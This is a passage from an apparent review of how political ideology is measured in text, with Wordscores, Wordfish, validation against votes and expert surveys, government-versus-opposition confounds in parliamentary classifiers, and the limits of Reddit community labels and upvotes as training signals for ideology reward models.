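
Slang and punctuation are legitimate clues for some purposes, such as helping a moderator decide which of two subreddits a misplaced post belongs in. Messick makes the same allowance for ability tests. When a job requires both subject knowledge and reading skill, a knowledge test that also depends on reading may predict performance well. The reading component is a flaw only if we interpret the score as a measure of knowledge alone.

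The defence holds only while the target and the setting stay the same. Cronbach and Meehl reply that test users often have to make predictions about new situations, where nobody has yet measured a correlation, and must then rely on an idea of what the test measures. A new moderation policy could change how people write in r/Conservative without changing what they believe, and the scorer's predictions would get worse for reasons unrelated to politics. The chatbot's immigration answer came from neither forum, so the original prediction target does not exist for it.

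Testing whether a scorer predicts how right-wing a panel of readers will find each chatbot answer would tell an auditor far more than testing its accuracy on Reddit posts. But the panel's judgments are useful only if they reflect ideology, so even an advocate of pure prediction would have to ask whether they do. Without a construct, the auditor would also have to repeat the test for every new chatbot, topic and style of answer, because nothing would justify applying the result from one to another.

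### What published text measures report

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems that score people on qualities such as teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. Developers can't observe these qualities directly, so they infer them using a measurement model, a statistical model that links the unobserved construct to observable data. That link depends on assumptions, and wrong assumptions can make the scores unfair. The forum scorer's main assumption is that a post's subreddit indicates its politics. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' answers. ValiTex, a framework specifically for text measures, calls for substantive evidence (a theoretical justification), structural evidence (how the model and its outputs behave) and external evidence (how the scores relate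 to independent information).

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, checked how much of this evidence researchers provide. They selected 17 influential language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social constructs such as hate, moral sentiment and political bias. They rated each paper on a seven-part checklist, giving a Yes for rigorous evidence, a Partial for informal or indirect checks and a No for no evidence. The table's last column counts the ratings for the eight papers on political ideology, bias or values.

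| Part of the checklist | All 17 papers (Yes / Partial / No) | Eight political papers (Yes / Partial / No) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the construct | 10 / 7 / 0 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Face and content validity | 6 / 11 / 0 | 2 / 6 / 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 / 12 / 4 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 / 11 / 6 | 0 / 5 / 3 |
| Predictive validity | 1 / 3 / 13 | 0 / 1 / 7 |
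| Handling of confounds | 0 / 14 / 3 | 0 / 7 / 1 |

The 17 papers most often lacked predictive evidence, but the lack of discriminant evidence seems more serious for an ideology scorer. It isn't obvious what real-world event the ideology of a single text should predict, whereas a scorer that tracks topic or style gives wrong answers about ideology. None of the papers fully showed that its measure was distinct from traits like these. Under the checklist, predicting subreddit labels earns only a Partial for predictive validity, so the forum scorer's held-out accuracy would not earn a Yes.

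These ratings cover only what each paper reported, so unpublished checks do not count. A Yes for reliability requires a formal check but not a good result, and one political paper received a Yes for showing that its results were unstable when the prompts changed. The standard for handling confounds is demanding, since a Yes requires formal causal methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that independent double-coding would make the ratings more reliable. In one case, their notes describe a study of news outlets, but their reference list gives a paper about single articles. Still, changing a few ratings would not alter the overall pattern.

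Li and colleagues recommend a two-step test for discriminant validity. Researchers first try to predict the score from possible confounds, such as length, style and topic. They then check whether adding the score to those confounds improves the prediction of an independent human label. Li and colleagues demonstrated the test by building a gratitude score for Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. Length and style explained 2% of the score's variation, but a summary of word frequencies, which they used to represent topic, explained 78%. Adding the score still improved prediction of the human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

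Li and colleagues also propose subtracting a baseline score. For the immigration answer, a language model would rewrite the text to remove its political position but keep its subject, and the auditor would subtract the rewrite's score from the original 1.2. If the rewrite scored 1.1, the position would account for only 0.1. However, the rewrite could introduce its own style. Li and colleagues do not test this method in their demonstration.

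The 78% figure is less damning than it first looks. The comments with the highest gratitude scores included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", and a summary of word frequencies would almost certainly pick up "thanks", which is an expression of gratitude rather than a confound. The same test on the forum scorer could show how much of the score comes from words like "border", but someone would first have to decide whether writing about the border reflects topic or ideology.

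## How political scientists tested earlier text scales

Political scientists have used computers to place texts between left and right since the early 2000s. Most of their methods have the same weakness as a forum scorer, because they infer a word's politics from who uses it. Researchers have spent two decades comparing the results with votes, expert opinion and human readers' judgments. Some of the failures they found would be easy to repeat with a reward model.

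### Wordscores

Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published Wordscores in 2003. A researcher starts with reference texts that already have positions, such as party manifestos that experts have placed on a scale. Suppose a left-wing reference text has position −1, a right-wing one has +1, and we count only three words.

| Word | Share of left text | Share of right text | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
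| equality | 75% | 25% | −0.5 |
| taxpayer | 15% | 45% | +0.5 |
| why | 10% | 30% | +0.5 |

For each word, we calculate the chance that someone who comes across it is reading the left text. For "equality", this is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75. The word's score is the average of the two reference positions, weighted by the chance of reading each text, so "equality" scores 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. A new document's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each word appears. If a new speech is 50% "equality", 10% "taxpayer" and 40% "why", its score is −0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0, the centre of the scale.

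Wordscores gave "why" a right-wing score because the right-wing reference text happened to contain more questions, even though the word itself isn't political. If the new speech is a left-wing politician's attack on a minister, Wordscores has placed it in the centre because it contains many questions.

Scores also bunch together. The two reference texts score −0.25 and +0.25 rather than −1 and +1, because both contain all three words. Laver and colleagues correct for this by stretching the raw scores.

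With two reference texts at −1 and +1, a word's score in Wordscores depends only on the ratio of its frequencies in the two texts. The simplest forum classifier adds up the logarithms of the same ratios, so it closely resembles Wordscores. The main difference is that experts supplied the reference positions for Wordscores, whereas a forum scorer's developer assumes them. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) notes that even with expert positions, the results depend on which reference texts the researcher picks.

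### Wordfish

In 2008 Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published Wordfish, which needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in document i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average λ_ij that depends on four quantities:

log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i

The document effect α_i is larger for longer documents, and the word effect ψ_j is larger for common words. The document's position is θ_i, and the weight β_j sets how strongly the word's use depends on position, much as a_j does in item response theory. If α is 0, ψ is 1 and β is 0.7, a document at +1 contains the word about 5.5 times on average, and a document at −1 about 1.3 times.

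The computer uses only the word counts and searches for the values that fit them best. Nothing in the equation refers to left or right, so θ measures whatever single difference best explains who uses which words. Its direction is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every θ and every β leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 text-scaling algorithms thousands of times on German and American texts. Among the algorithms whose scores shifted least with the settings, including Wordfish, between 19% and 53% of runs had left and right reversed.

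A reversed scale is easy to correct if we know where one party belongs, but it is harder to notice when a scale measures something other than ideology. In *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, Rheault and Cochrane applied Wordfish to US House speeches from 1873 to 2016. The main dimension was the difference between nineteenth-century and modern language, and both parties moved along it together. Its correlation with positions based on votes was −0.03 from 1921 onwards, compared with 0.83 when they used only the five most recent Congresses.

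Regional differences in word choice can also bias scales based on word counts. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham 2023) gives the example "What do y'all think about Biden?" The question is neutral, but "y'all" is more common in the American South, where more voters dislike Joe Biden, so a model based on word counts could score the question as criticism.

Researchers have to interpret a Wordfish dimension after fitting the model, by reading the words with the largest weights and comparing the estimated positions with outside evidence. They have to do the same for a forum scorer, even though its labels fix which end of the scale is r/Conservative.

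### Four outside yardsticks

Expert surveys ask political scientists to place parties on a left–right scale. The experts judge parties by everything they know about them, including history and reputation, so a correct reading of a manifesto could differ from their placements. The surveys are also infrequent. When Rheault and Cochrane tested their text scale on the United States, they had only six expert placements, covering two parties at three dates. Their scale correlated with these placements at 0.98, but any scale that keeps Democrats and Republicans well apart would do nearly as well.

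Roll-call scales use legislators' recorded votes. The best known, DW-NOMINATE, places members of the US Congress close together if they tend to vote alike. It can misplace members who vote against their own party because they find it too moderate. "The Squad", a small group of very progressive House Democrats, score as moderates because they sometimes vote with Republicans against Democratic bills. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) reproduced the problem in a simulation that gave four legislators 80 protest votes each. A standard model then placed them too near the centre. Burnham argues that DW-NOMINATE succeeds as a measure of which party someone prefers to vote with, but fails as a measure of how extreme their policy preferences are. In countries like Canada, where members nearly always vote with their party, votes provide little information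 about either trait in individual members.

In the Comparative Manifestos Project, trained coders assign each statement in a party's programme to a category, and researchers combine the categories into a left–right score. How they combine them matters a great deal. The project's original index uses 26 policy items and leaves out equality and the environment. Rheault and Cochrane's scale for the US House correlated only 0.62 with that index, but 0.74 with one that uses all 56 items and 0.90 with a third that also takes account of a party's past positions. All three indices used the same coding of the manifestos. A researcher who reported only the last figure would make the scale look much better than one who reported only the first.

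The fourth way to test a scale is to compare it with human readers' judgments. In 2013 Will Lowe and Kenneth Benoit proposed checking Wordfish against systematic human judgments of the same texts, which avoids comparing a speech with a vote or a reputation. Readers bring their own stereotypes, as Shen and Rosé's crowdworkers did. They also agree less about finer distinctions. For *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (2023), Le Mens and Gallego had about 20 Americans rate each of 900 tweets by members of Congress. The reliability of the average rating was 0.92 across all the tweets but 0.80 among Democrats' tweets alone.

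When a text scale doesn't match one of these benchmarks, either could be wrong. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) notes that the same politician's position can differ greatly depending on whether it is based on votes or campaign platforms.

### High correlations from party alone

A text scale can also correlate highly with a benchmark just by separating the parties. Suppose two equally large parties have average positions of −1 and +1, and members of each party vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A score that records only party membership will correlate at 0.96 with members' true positions, even though it contains no information about differences within either party.

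*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compares methods of predicting the voting-based positions of 225 Swiss members of parliament. Predictions from GPT-5, a language model, had a correlation of 0.94 with those positions without special training. A baseline that seems to assign each member their party's average position reached 0.97, with less than half the average error.

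*Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2010) describes a classifier that Daniel Diermeier and colleagues trained to tell liberal US senators from conservative ones by their speeches. Its accuracy was up to 94% on the 25 most liberal and 25 most conservative senators, but as low as 52% on moderates. Of the 50 extreme senators in the test, 44 also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may have recognised their individual speaking styles.

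Correlations within each party are therefore more informative than a correlation across the whole legislature. The equivalent test for a forum scorer is whether it can rank posts within r/Conservative from moderate to extreme.

### When government and opposition changed places

Hirst and colleagues tried to repeat the American work in Canada and began to doubt what their classifier had learned. They used speeches from the 36th Parliament (1997–2000), when the Liberals governed and two conservative parties were in opposition. They combined each member's speeches into one document and counted the words. They trained a support-vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell Liberals from conservatives, and tested it on members left out of the training data.

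The classifier was most accurate on question period, when opposition members put hostile questions to ministers. The words that best identified Liberals included "hon" and "member", because ministers reply to "the hon. member for Halifax West". The words that best identified conservatives included "why" and "prime", as in "Prime Minister". Hirst and colleagues suspected that it was partly separating answers from questions.

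They could test this because the parties had swapped roles by the 39th Parliament (2006–2008), when the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. A classifier should still have worked reasonably well after the swap if it had learned ideology, but failed if it had learned the parties' roles. The results for the English text follow.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger side |
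|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 36th | 39th | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

In a later blog post, Hirst wrote that the classifier gave "systematically wrong answers" about the Conservative government. The accuracies alone do not quite show that. A classifier from the 36th Parliament that called everyone in the 39th a Liberal would have been right 44.2% of the time, and one from the 39th that called everyone in the 36th a conservative would have been right 34.5% of the time. The actual results are very close to these figures, so the classifiers may have lost their ability to separate the parties and put nearly everyone on the side that was larger in training, rather than reversing the two sides. Either way, whatever they had learned about ideology was too weak to help. Changes in topic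 between the two parliaments could also have contributed.

The individual words give better evidence of reversal. Four of the ten words that best identified Liberals in question period in the 36th Parliament ("member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois") identified Conservatives in the 39th. "Prime" was the conservatives' top word in the 36th and the Liberals' second in the 39th. Ministers of either party say "we" when they speak for the government, and opposition members of either party mention the Prime Minister.

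Emotional tone also depended on whether a party was in government or opposition. Hirst and colleagues counted each member's positive and negative emotion words and guessed the member's party from the difference alone. For question period, this was 81.0% accurate in the 36th Parliament and 72.2% accurate in the 39th. Positive words were typical of the governing party both times, the Liberals in the 36th and the Conservatives in the 39th. Someone who saw only the results for the 36th might have concluded that liberals are more positive than conservatives.

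In another test, they grouped the left-wing opposition parties with the conservative ones and used the classifier to separate government from opposition. In the 36th Parliament, accuracy in question period barely changed, from 96.9% to 95.6%. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing different years. The Liberals sat between the left-wing and conservative parties, so no single dividing line on a left–right scale could have separated them from both. In the 39th Parliament, accuracy fell to 78.2%. That result is harder to interpret because all the opposition parties were to the left of the Conservatives, so a left–right scale could also have separated government from opposition.

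The classifier may still have detected some ideology. When Hirst and colleagues trained and tested it on both parliaments together, using only members who had served in just one of them, it identified party with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for guessing. Government and opposition roles could not have produced this result by themselves, since each party had held both. But the classifier could instead have used the issues each party raised in each period.

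The European Parliament is a useful comparison because it has no government and opposition in the usual sense. Hirst reports that a classifier could separate left-wing from right-wing speakers there "with a fairly high accuracy", though the blog post gives no figure. The typical left-wing words were "unions", "equality" and "gender", and the typical right-wing words were "subsidiarity", "competitiveness" and "Christian". These words seem much more ideological than "why" and "member", though the difference could also reflect which subjects each side prefers to discuss.

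Government and opposition roles can also be detected in speeches from many other parliaments. Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, trained simple classifiers on speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments. In 15 of the 24 parliaments where they tested both tasks, the classifier was better at telling government from opposition than left from right. In Hungary, it scored 84.9 out of 100 on government–opposition and 55.8 on left–right. The comparison slightly favors the government–opposition task, because its test reused speakers from the training data where possible, while the left–right test used only new speakers. No speaker in the Hungarian data changed roles, so the government–opposition classifier there could have learned to recognize parties or individuals instead of roles.

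### The same pattern in the US Senate

Sapiro-Gheiler's *Read My Lips* (2018) provides a larger test, though apparently not by design. It covers the ten Senates from the 104th to the 113th (1995–2014). For each Senate, Sapiro-Gheiler trained classifiers to identify senators' parties from their speeches, then tested them on the other nine. One type of classifier was a decision tree, which sorts senators by a series of checks, such as whether they said "Iraq" more than 100 times.

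Some trees did far worse than a coin toss. The tree from the 110th Senate classified only 22.5% of senators in the 105th correctly. Sapiro-Gheiler suggested that words might switch parties when control of the chamber changes, with "budget" associated with the majority and "veto" with the minority, but left the question for future work.

The published figures allow a direct check if we sort pairs of different Senates by whether the same party had the majority in both. Republicans controlled the 104th to 106th, 108th and 109th Senates, and Democrats controlled the 110th to 113th. We leave out the 107th because control changed partway through.

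| Majority in the two Senates | Number of pairs | Average accuracy of the tree | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party | 32 | 77% | 52–89% |
| Opposite parties | 40 | 35% | 23–49% |

The two ranges do not overlap. Majority control fits the whole pattern, while distance in time and the presidency can't explain it. A tree from the 104th Senate was 76% accurate on the 109th, ten years later, but a tree from the 109th was only 34% accurate on the 110th, which came next. Trees from Republican Senates under Bill Clinton worked well on Republican Senates under George W. Bush. Trees from the divided 107th Senate were only slightly better than chance on most other Senates.

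The other three types of classifier were more robust. A support-vector machine trained on the 109th Senate was 77% accurate on the 110th, perhaps because it used many more words than a decision tree did. It may also have learned to identify individual senators, since most of them served in both. But whenever these classifiers were less than 50% accurate, different parties again controlled the two Senates. More complex models may therefore depend less on role words but still use them.

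### Two repairs

If researchers know that a confound exists, they can include it in the model. In Wordfish's terms, they could add a variable g_i, equal to 1 for a government speaker and 0 for an opposition speaker:

log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i + γ_j g_i

A word like "member" could then get a large γ, which measures its link to being in government, and a β near zero.

Rheault and Cochrane placed parties on a left–right scale using a small neural network that learns to predict each word in a speech from up to 20 words on either side, together with the speaker's party and parliament. For Canada, they also controlled for the speaker's province, whether the speaker was in the cabinet, and whether the speaker's party was in power. The network produces a list of 200 numbers for each party in each parliament, and the direction in which these lists differ most serves as the left–right scale. The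 scale correlated 0.87 with expert surveys in Canada and 0.91 in Britain. Their main results don't include the same model without the controls, so it is unclear how much the controls helped. In Britain, where they controlled only for cabinet membership, the second most important dimension still separated the party in power from the opposition. In the United States, the words nearest the right-wing end of the scale included "bureaucracy" and "free enterprise", but also "Nebraska" and "Missouri River".

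This repair works only if ideology and the confound are not perfectly correlated. Canadian parties move in and out of government, so the data include speeches from the same party in both roles. If the Liberals had always governed, no statistical method could have separated Liberal language from government language in these speeches. Forum labels have a severe form of this problem, because every post labeled "r/Conservative" was written in r/Conservative. To separate the forum's habits from its politics, a developer would need posts by conservatives in other forums or by left-wing users in r/Conservative.

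Benjamin Lauderdale and Alexander Herzog proposed a different fix in 2016. As Sapiro-Gheiler describes it, they divide the speeches into separate debates, run Wordfish on each debate, and then combine the results into one position per speaker. Because everyone in a debate on farm subsidies is discussing the same topic, the word "farm" should no longer make a speaker look right-wing. The method does not remove the effect of speakers' roles, because ministers still speak as ministers in every debate, and controlling for topic can even make that effect easier to see. In the Irish parliament, Lauderdale and Herzog found that the main dimension separated government from opposition.

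### Asking a language model

Modern language models can score ideology without being trained on party labels. Le Mens and Gallego use a method they call "asking and averaging". They give a model a tweet or one sentence of a longer text and ask it to place the text on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if the text isn't political. They then average the answers over a whole document or author. A reward model has no "NA" option, so it scores nonpolitical texts too.

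Le Mens and Gallego tested how well language models score ideology in US tweets, British manifestos and European Parliament speeches in ten languages. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with human ratings or roll-call positions, depending on the test. The researchers also trained classifiers on about a million tweets by members of Congress, labelled by party, which is close to how developers train ideology reward models. None of these classifiers matched the best language models, and they were especially weak at capturing differences within a party. This is probably the most direct evidence that training on group labels misses some of what readers recognise as ideology.

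Burnham's Semantic Scaling uses a language model for a narrower task, which is to decide whether each document implies specific statements written by the researcher, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans". Burnham then treats the counts of these decisions like survey answers and fits an item response model. Because the researcher chooses the statements, they can build one scale from views on public policy and another from feelings about parties and politicians.

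For 10,000 politically active Twitter users, scores based on feelings correlated 0.90 with Tweetscores, an established measure based on whom people follow, while scores based on policy correlated 0.82. Burnham also took the 100 users on whom Tweetscores and the combined scale disagreed most and had a research assistant read 25 tweets by each. The assistant's judgments correlated 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and 0.18 with Tweetscores. This supports Semantic Scaling, but the comparison gave it an advantage because the assistant read tweets and Tweetscores doesn't use their text.

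For members of Congress, Semantic Scaling's scores correlated at 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE, but they placed the Squad further right than most people would expect. This happened because Squad members often criticised Democratic leaders, and the combined scale counted criticism of Democrats as right-wing. Burnham could trace the error to particular statements and remove them from the scale.

More recent tests are broadly encouraging. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the British and European tests with newer models. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, performed within the range of the older models on the manifestos but did worse than GPT-4o on the speeches. GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, did better than JEV. But the manifestos, speeches and human ratings have been public for years, so the newer models may have been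 trained on them.

Parschan tested 17 algorithms, several of them based on language models, and measured how far a change of settings moved all the parties' scores in the same direction. For 13 algorithms, these shifts accounted for less than 10% of the variation that remained after allowing for party, country and type of text. The figure was 28% for Semantic Scaling and 81% for CGCoT, another method that prompts a language model. The CGCoT figure comes from only four combinations of settings, and it fell to 36% once Parschan turned all the scales the same way round, so some prompts had evidently swapped left and right. The measure ignores changes in the parties' order, so an algorithm with a low percentage may still be unstable.

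### Reading the text or remembering the author

Language models also contain a lot of information about politicians and may use it when scoring their text. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, gave a model pairs of US senators' names, without any text, and asked which senator was more liberal or conservative. They used the Bradley–Terry method to turn the answers into a scale, which correlated strongly with existing measures. They argue that the model combined information from many sources rather than simply repeating published scores. But a model that can place senators by name alone could score their tweets well while making little use of the arguments in the tweets.

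Experiments that change only the name attached to a text show that the name can affect a language model's judgment. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that language models judged the same Austrian political statements more positively when researchers attributed them to the Greens or Social Democrats, and more negatively when they attributed them to the two main parties of the right. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), Yeste, Greco and colleagues had a model play 791 invented people reacting to posts by three Spanish party leaders. Naming any leader reduced support for identical text, and the reduction was nearly twice as large for Santiago Abascal, who leads the right-wing party VOX, as for the other two. The order of the leaders matched Spanish opinion polls, but it fitted polls from before the model's training cutoff better than recent ones, as we would expect if the model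 was relying on reputations learned in training. The experiment measured support rather than ideological position, so it doesn't show how far a name would move a left–right score.

Le Mens and Gallego reduced the risk that models would score an author's reputation instead of the text by leaving authors' names out of the prompt and choosing tweets posted after GPT-4's training data ended. That data could not have included the tweets or commentary on them. GPT-4 could still have recognised a senator's favourite slogan or a name in the text, and the prompt did identify the author as a member of Congress. Burnham's results for Twitter users are stronger evidence that models can score political text by its content, because training data is unlikely to cover the reputations of thousands of ordinary people.

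A chatbot's answer, like text by an ordinary user, has no famous author. To judge how well a language model would score it, results for ordinary users are therefore a better guide than results for senators. The answer may still mention famous people, and their names could affect the score. A simple check is to replace "Trump" or "Sanders" with an invented name wherever the argument doesn't depend on the person, and see whether the score changes.

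## What community labels record

The forum scorer's first premise was that posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats differ in ideology. Almost nobody would dispute this about the forums as a whole, but a scorer learns from individual posts. Each post's label comes from something a person did, such as commenting in a forum, upvoting a reply or joining a platform. People do these things for many reasons, not all of them political, so how much ideology a label captures depends on the act that produced it.

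### Posting in a subreddit

Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from these same two forums. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) picked 1,000 users from each forum whose comments there had a positive average score (upvotes minus downvotes), and labelled them Republican or Democratic. Five annotators read samples of the users' comments and guessed each user's side. Their guesses matched the label 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 92% of the time.

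The forum is therefore a good indicator of a user's party when its regulars approve of that user, but a developer who collects every post does not select for that approval. Even when the label is right about the author, it may be a poor description of a particular comment. Lee and colleagues report that 88.6% of Reddit comments have five tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for a political argument.

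Some people post in a political forum to argue with its members. Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, found an example in r/AgainstHateSubreddits, where people denounce forums they consider prejudiced. Among the users they studied, self-described right-wing authoritarians devoted the largest share of their activity to it. Kitchener and colleagues suspect that the forum's members had been attacking a meme forum these users belonged to, and that the users went there to respond. Labelling posts by the forum's apparent lean would have mislabelled these users' politics.

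Moderators have the opposite effect. They remove comments and ban users, so the surviving posts show what the moderators tolerate. Suppose the moderators of a conservative forum deleted every comment in favour of abortion rights. The forum would look more uniform, and a scorer could more easily distinguish it from a liberal one, even though conservatives in general would be no more united.

These effects may be stronger on one side than the other. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) used a GPT model to classify Reddit comments from 2016 and found that a much larger share supported the forum's own candidate in the Clinton subreddit than in the Trump subreddit. If we labelled every comment by its forum, the "Trump" label would be wrong more often than the "Clinton" label.

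### Three ways to find conservatives on Reddit

Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens (2022), in *Classification without (Proper) Representation*, tested whether it matters how researchers decide who is conservative. They searched Reddit comments from December 2005 to December 2019 for three signs of political affiliation:

- **Flair**, a short tag that users display next to their names in some forums, such as "Reagan Republican". This gave 16,451 users.
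- **Self-declarations**, such as "I only vote Republican". This gave 30,503 users.
- **Participation** in one of 24 political subreddits, leaving out anyone who took part on both sides. This gave 526,875 users.

Community labels are attractive because participation in political subreddits supplied 17 times as many users as self-declarations did. But only the users who also declared their ideology can be checked against their own words. About 13,500 people did both, which is about 44% of the self-declared users and less than 3% of the participation group.

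The groups also differ in political makeup and behavior. Conservatives make up 65% of the participation group but only 41% of the self-declared group, and Alkiek and colleagues conclude that conservatives are more likely than liberals to be active in openly partisan forums. Participants in those forums also write more toxic replies across Reddit than people with flair or self-declarations, and they comment in a narrower range of subreddits. A scorer trained on partisan forums therefore learns "left" and "right" from unusually abrasive people. The labels are also broad, since "liberal" covers users of both r/Marxism and r/hillaryclinton, and "conservative" covers users of both r/Libertarian and r/Conservative.

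Alkiek and colleagues then trained classifiers on each group and tested them on all three. The text classifier was a RoBERTa model that averaged its predictions over up to 20 randomly chosen comments from each user, excluding any self-declarations. The table gives its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random conservative and a random liberal in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on flair | Tested on self-declarations | Tested on participation | Tested on all users |
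|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 70.8% | 60.6% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| Self-declarations | 61.2% | 61.1% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| Participation | 67.1% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

None of these classifiers is reliable. Classifiers that used usernames did worse than guessing when tested on all users, and those that used the subreddits where people comment reached 59.6% at best. Alkiek and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of political users, and that a model trained on one kind may not work on another.

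For text, the table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The classifier trained on participation came close to the specialised classifiers on the other two groups (67.1% against 70.8%, and 60.7% against 61.1%), and it did better on flair users than on its own group. Its much larger training set may partly explain this. The scores are probably low because the comments were chosen at random. If someone mostly discusses football, a random 20 of their comments will contain little politics, however accurate their label is.

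Some labels are false. Alkiek and colleagues found 5,524 users who declared opposing affiliations within 90 days, through flair or in comments. These users wrote an average of 266 comments a month, while ordinary political users wrote 82. Of their accounts, 29% were later suspended or deleted, compared with 17.5% for users who changed sides over a year or more. A few may have suddenly changed their minds, but Alkiek and colleagues think most were provocateurs. Because these users write so much, they make up a larger share of a dataset of posts than of a dataset of people.

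### Flair and the Political Compass

An advantage of flair is that people choose it to describe their own politics. Kitchener and colleagues collected it from about 91,000 users of r/PoliticalCompassMemes, a forum for jokes about other people's ideologies. Its flairs come from the Political Compass, an online test with two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Users can also call themselves centrist on either or both axes, which gives nine possible positions.

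Kitchener and colleagues recorded up to 1,000 posts and 1,000 comments from each user, and counted how often the user was active in each subreddit. They removed the most popular political subreddits, though some smaller ones remained. They then tried to predict each user's flair from the remaining activity.

| What they predicted | From activity | Guessing the largest class | From comment text | Guessing the largest class |
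|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left or right | 82.4% | 56.1% | 73.2% | 54.1% |
| Economic left, centre or right | 57.7% | 36.6% | 49.0% | 35.1% |
| Libertarian or authoritarian | 82.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 76.6% |

Economically right-wing users were the most active in r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky trading, and libertarians were the most active in r/Bitcoin. The abstract gives an accuracy of 90.63% for the economic axis, but that figure is the AUC. The AUC for the social axis was 79%, which suggests that activity carries some information about users' social views. Activity may seem to predict this axis poorly because about four in five users were on the libertarian side, which left a classifier little room to improve on guessing that everyone was libertarian.

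These results give some support to community labels, because they show that where people spend time online is related to their ideology. They also show that the labels reflect many other differences between users. If right-wing users are more interested in trading, a right-wing community will contain more traders, and a scorer can learn to recognise traders.

Alkiek and colleagues got far weaker results from the same kind of information. They required only 10 comments per user, compared with 50 for Kitchener and colleagues, and they used only the 1,000 largest subreddits. Their activity classifier scored 50.8% when they trained and tested it on people labelled by participation, so it probably worked badly for reasons unrelated to the labels.

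Some users of a joke forum may adopt the flair of an ideology they despise to mock it. Kitchener and colleagues doubt that this matters much, but they did not measure it. Users can also override their test result, so flair is closer to symbolic than to operational ideology.

On the other hand, flair varies within a single forum. Users of every ideology in r/PoliticalCompassMemes say "based" to express approval and "cringe" to express disapproval. Kitchener and colleagues blame this shared slang for the weaker results from text. But it is an advantage for someone building an ideology scorer, because the scorer can't use shared slang to tell the sides apart. In r/Conservative and r/democrats, by contrast, each forum's habits belong to only one side.

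### What an upvote rewards

Votes within a community provide another kind of label. Kumar and colleagues treat a later comment as preferred over an earlier one if it has at least twice the upvotes, which allows for the extra time early comments have to collect votes. They applied this rule only to direct replies to posts that ask a question, dropped pairs in which one reply had more than five times as many sentences as the other, and kept at most five pairs from each thread.

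Suppose someone asks in r/Conservative whether their state should cut its income tax. The first reply argues carefully for the cut and gets 20 upvotes. Two hours later, someone posts a joke about the Democratic governor and gets 60. Under this rule the joke is the preferred answer, and a reward model trained on the pair will learn to score it higher, even though only the first reply argues for a conservative policy.

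Cases like this are probably common, because two replies in a partisan forum usually come from people on the same side and tend to differ less in ideology than in wit, clarity, timing or loyalty to the group. Voters who agree with both replies will upvote the one they enjoy more. A reply near the top of the page also gets more readers, and so more chances to win votes. The rule about timing only partly corrects for this advantage.

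Adding the subreddit's name raised the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' reward model on political pairs by only 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that votes don't mainly express political agreement. If they did, the name should help a lot, since supporters of Bernie Sanders and readers of r/Conservative would upvote opposite answers. The result is not conclusive, because the model may be able to infer the subreddit from the question alone. In a related experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that the subreddit's name helped a language model less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question.

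Other results suggest that votes do reflect something specific to each community. Kumar and colleagues trained a language model to write answers for a named subreddit, then had it write answers with a random subreddit's name instead. They asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in the real subreddit. It chose the mismatched answer in only 41% of political comparisons, the lowest figure among the five subject areas, though it may have relied on stereotypes about each forum. Human raters also compared the model with one trained without subreddit names. For r/Conservative, they preferred the version with names by 50.6% to 27.6%, but on only 29 questions. Neither test separates a community's political views from its taste in writing.

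In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate each community's taste in style. They had a language model rewrite comments from 13 subreddits to be more or less formal, humorous, sarcastic and so on, while keeping the content the same. A second model, trained separately on each subreddit's votes, predicted how many votes the original and the rewrite would get. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much the community rewards the change in style.

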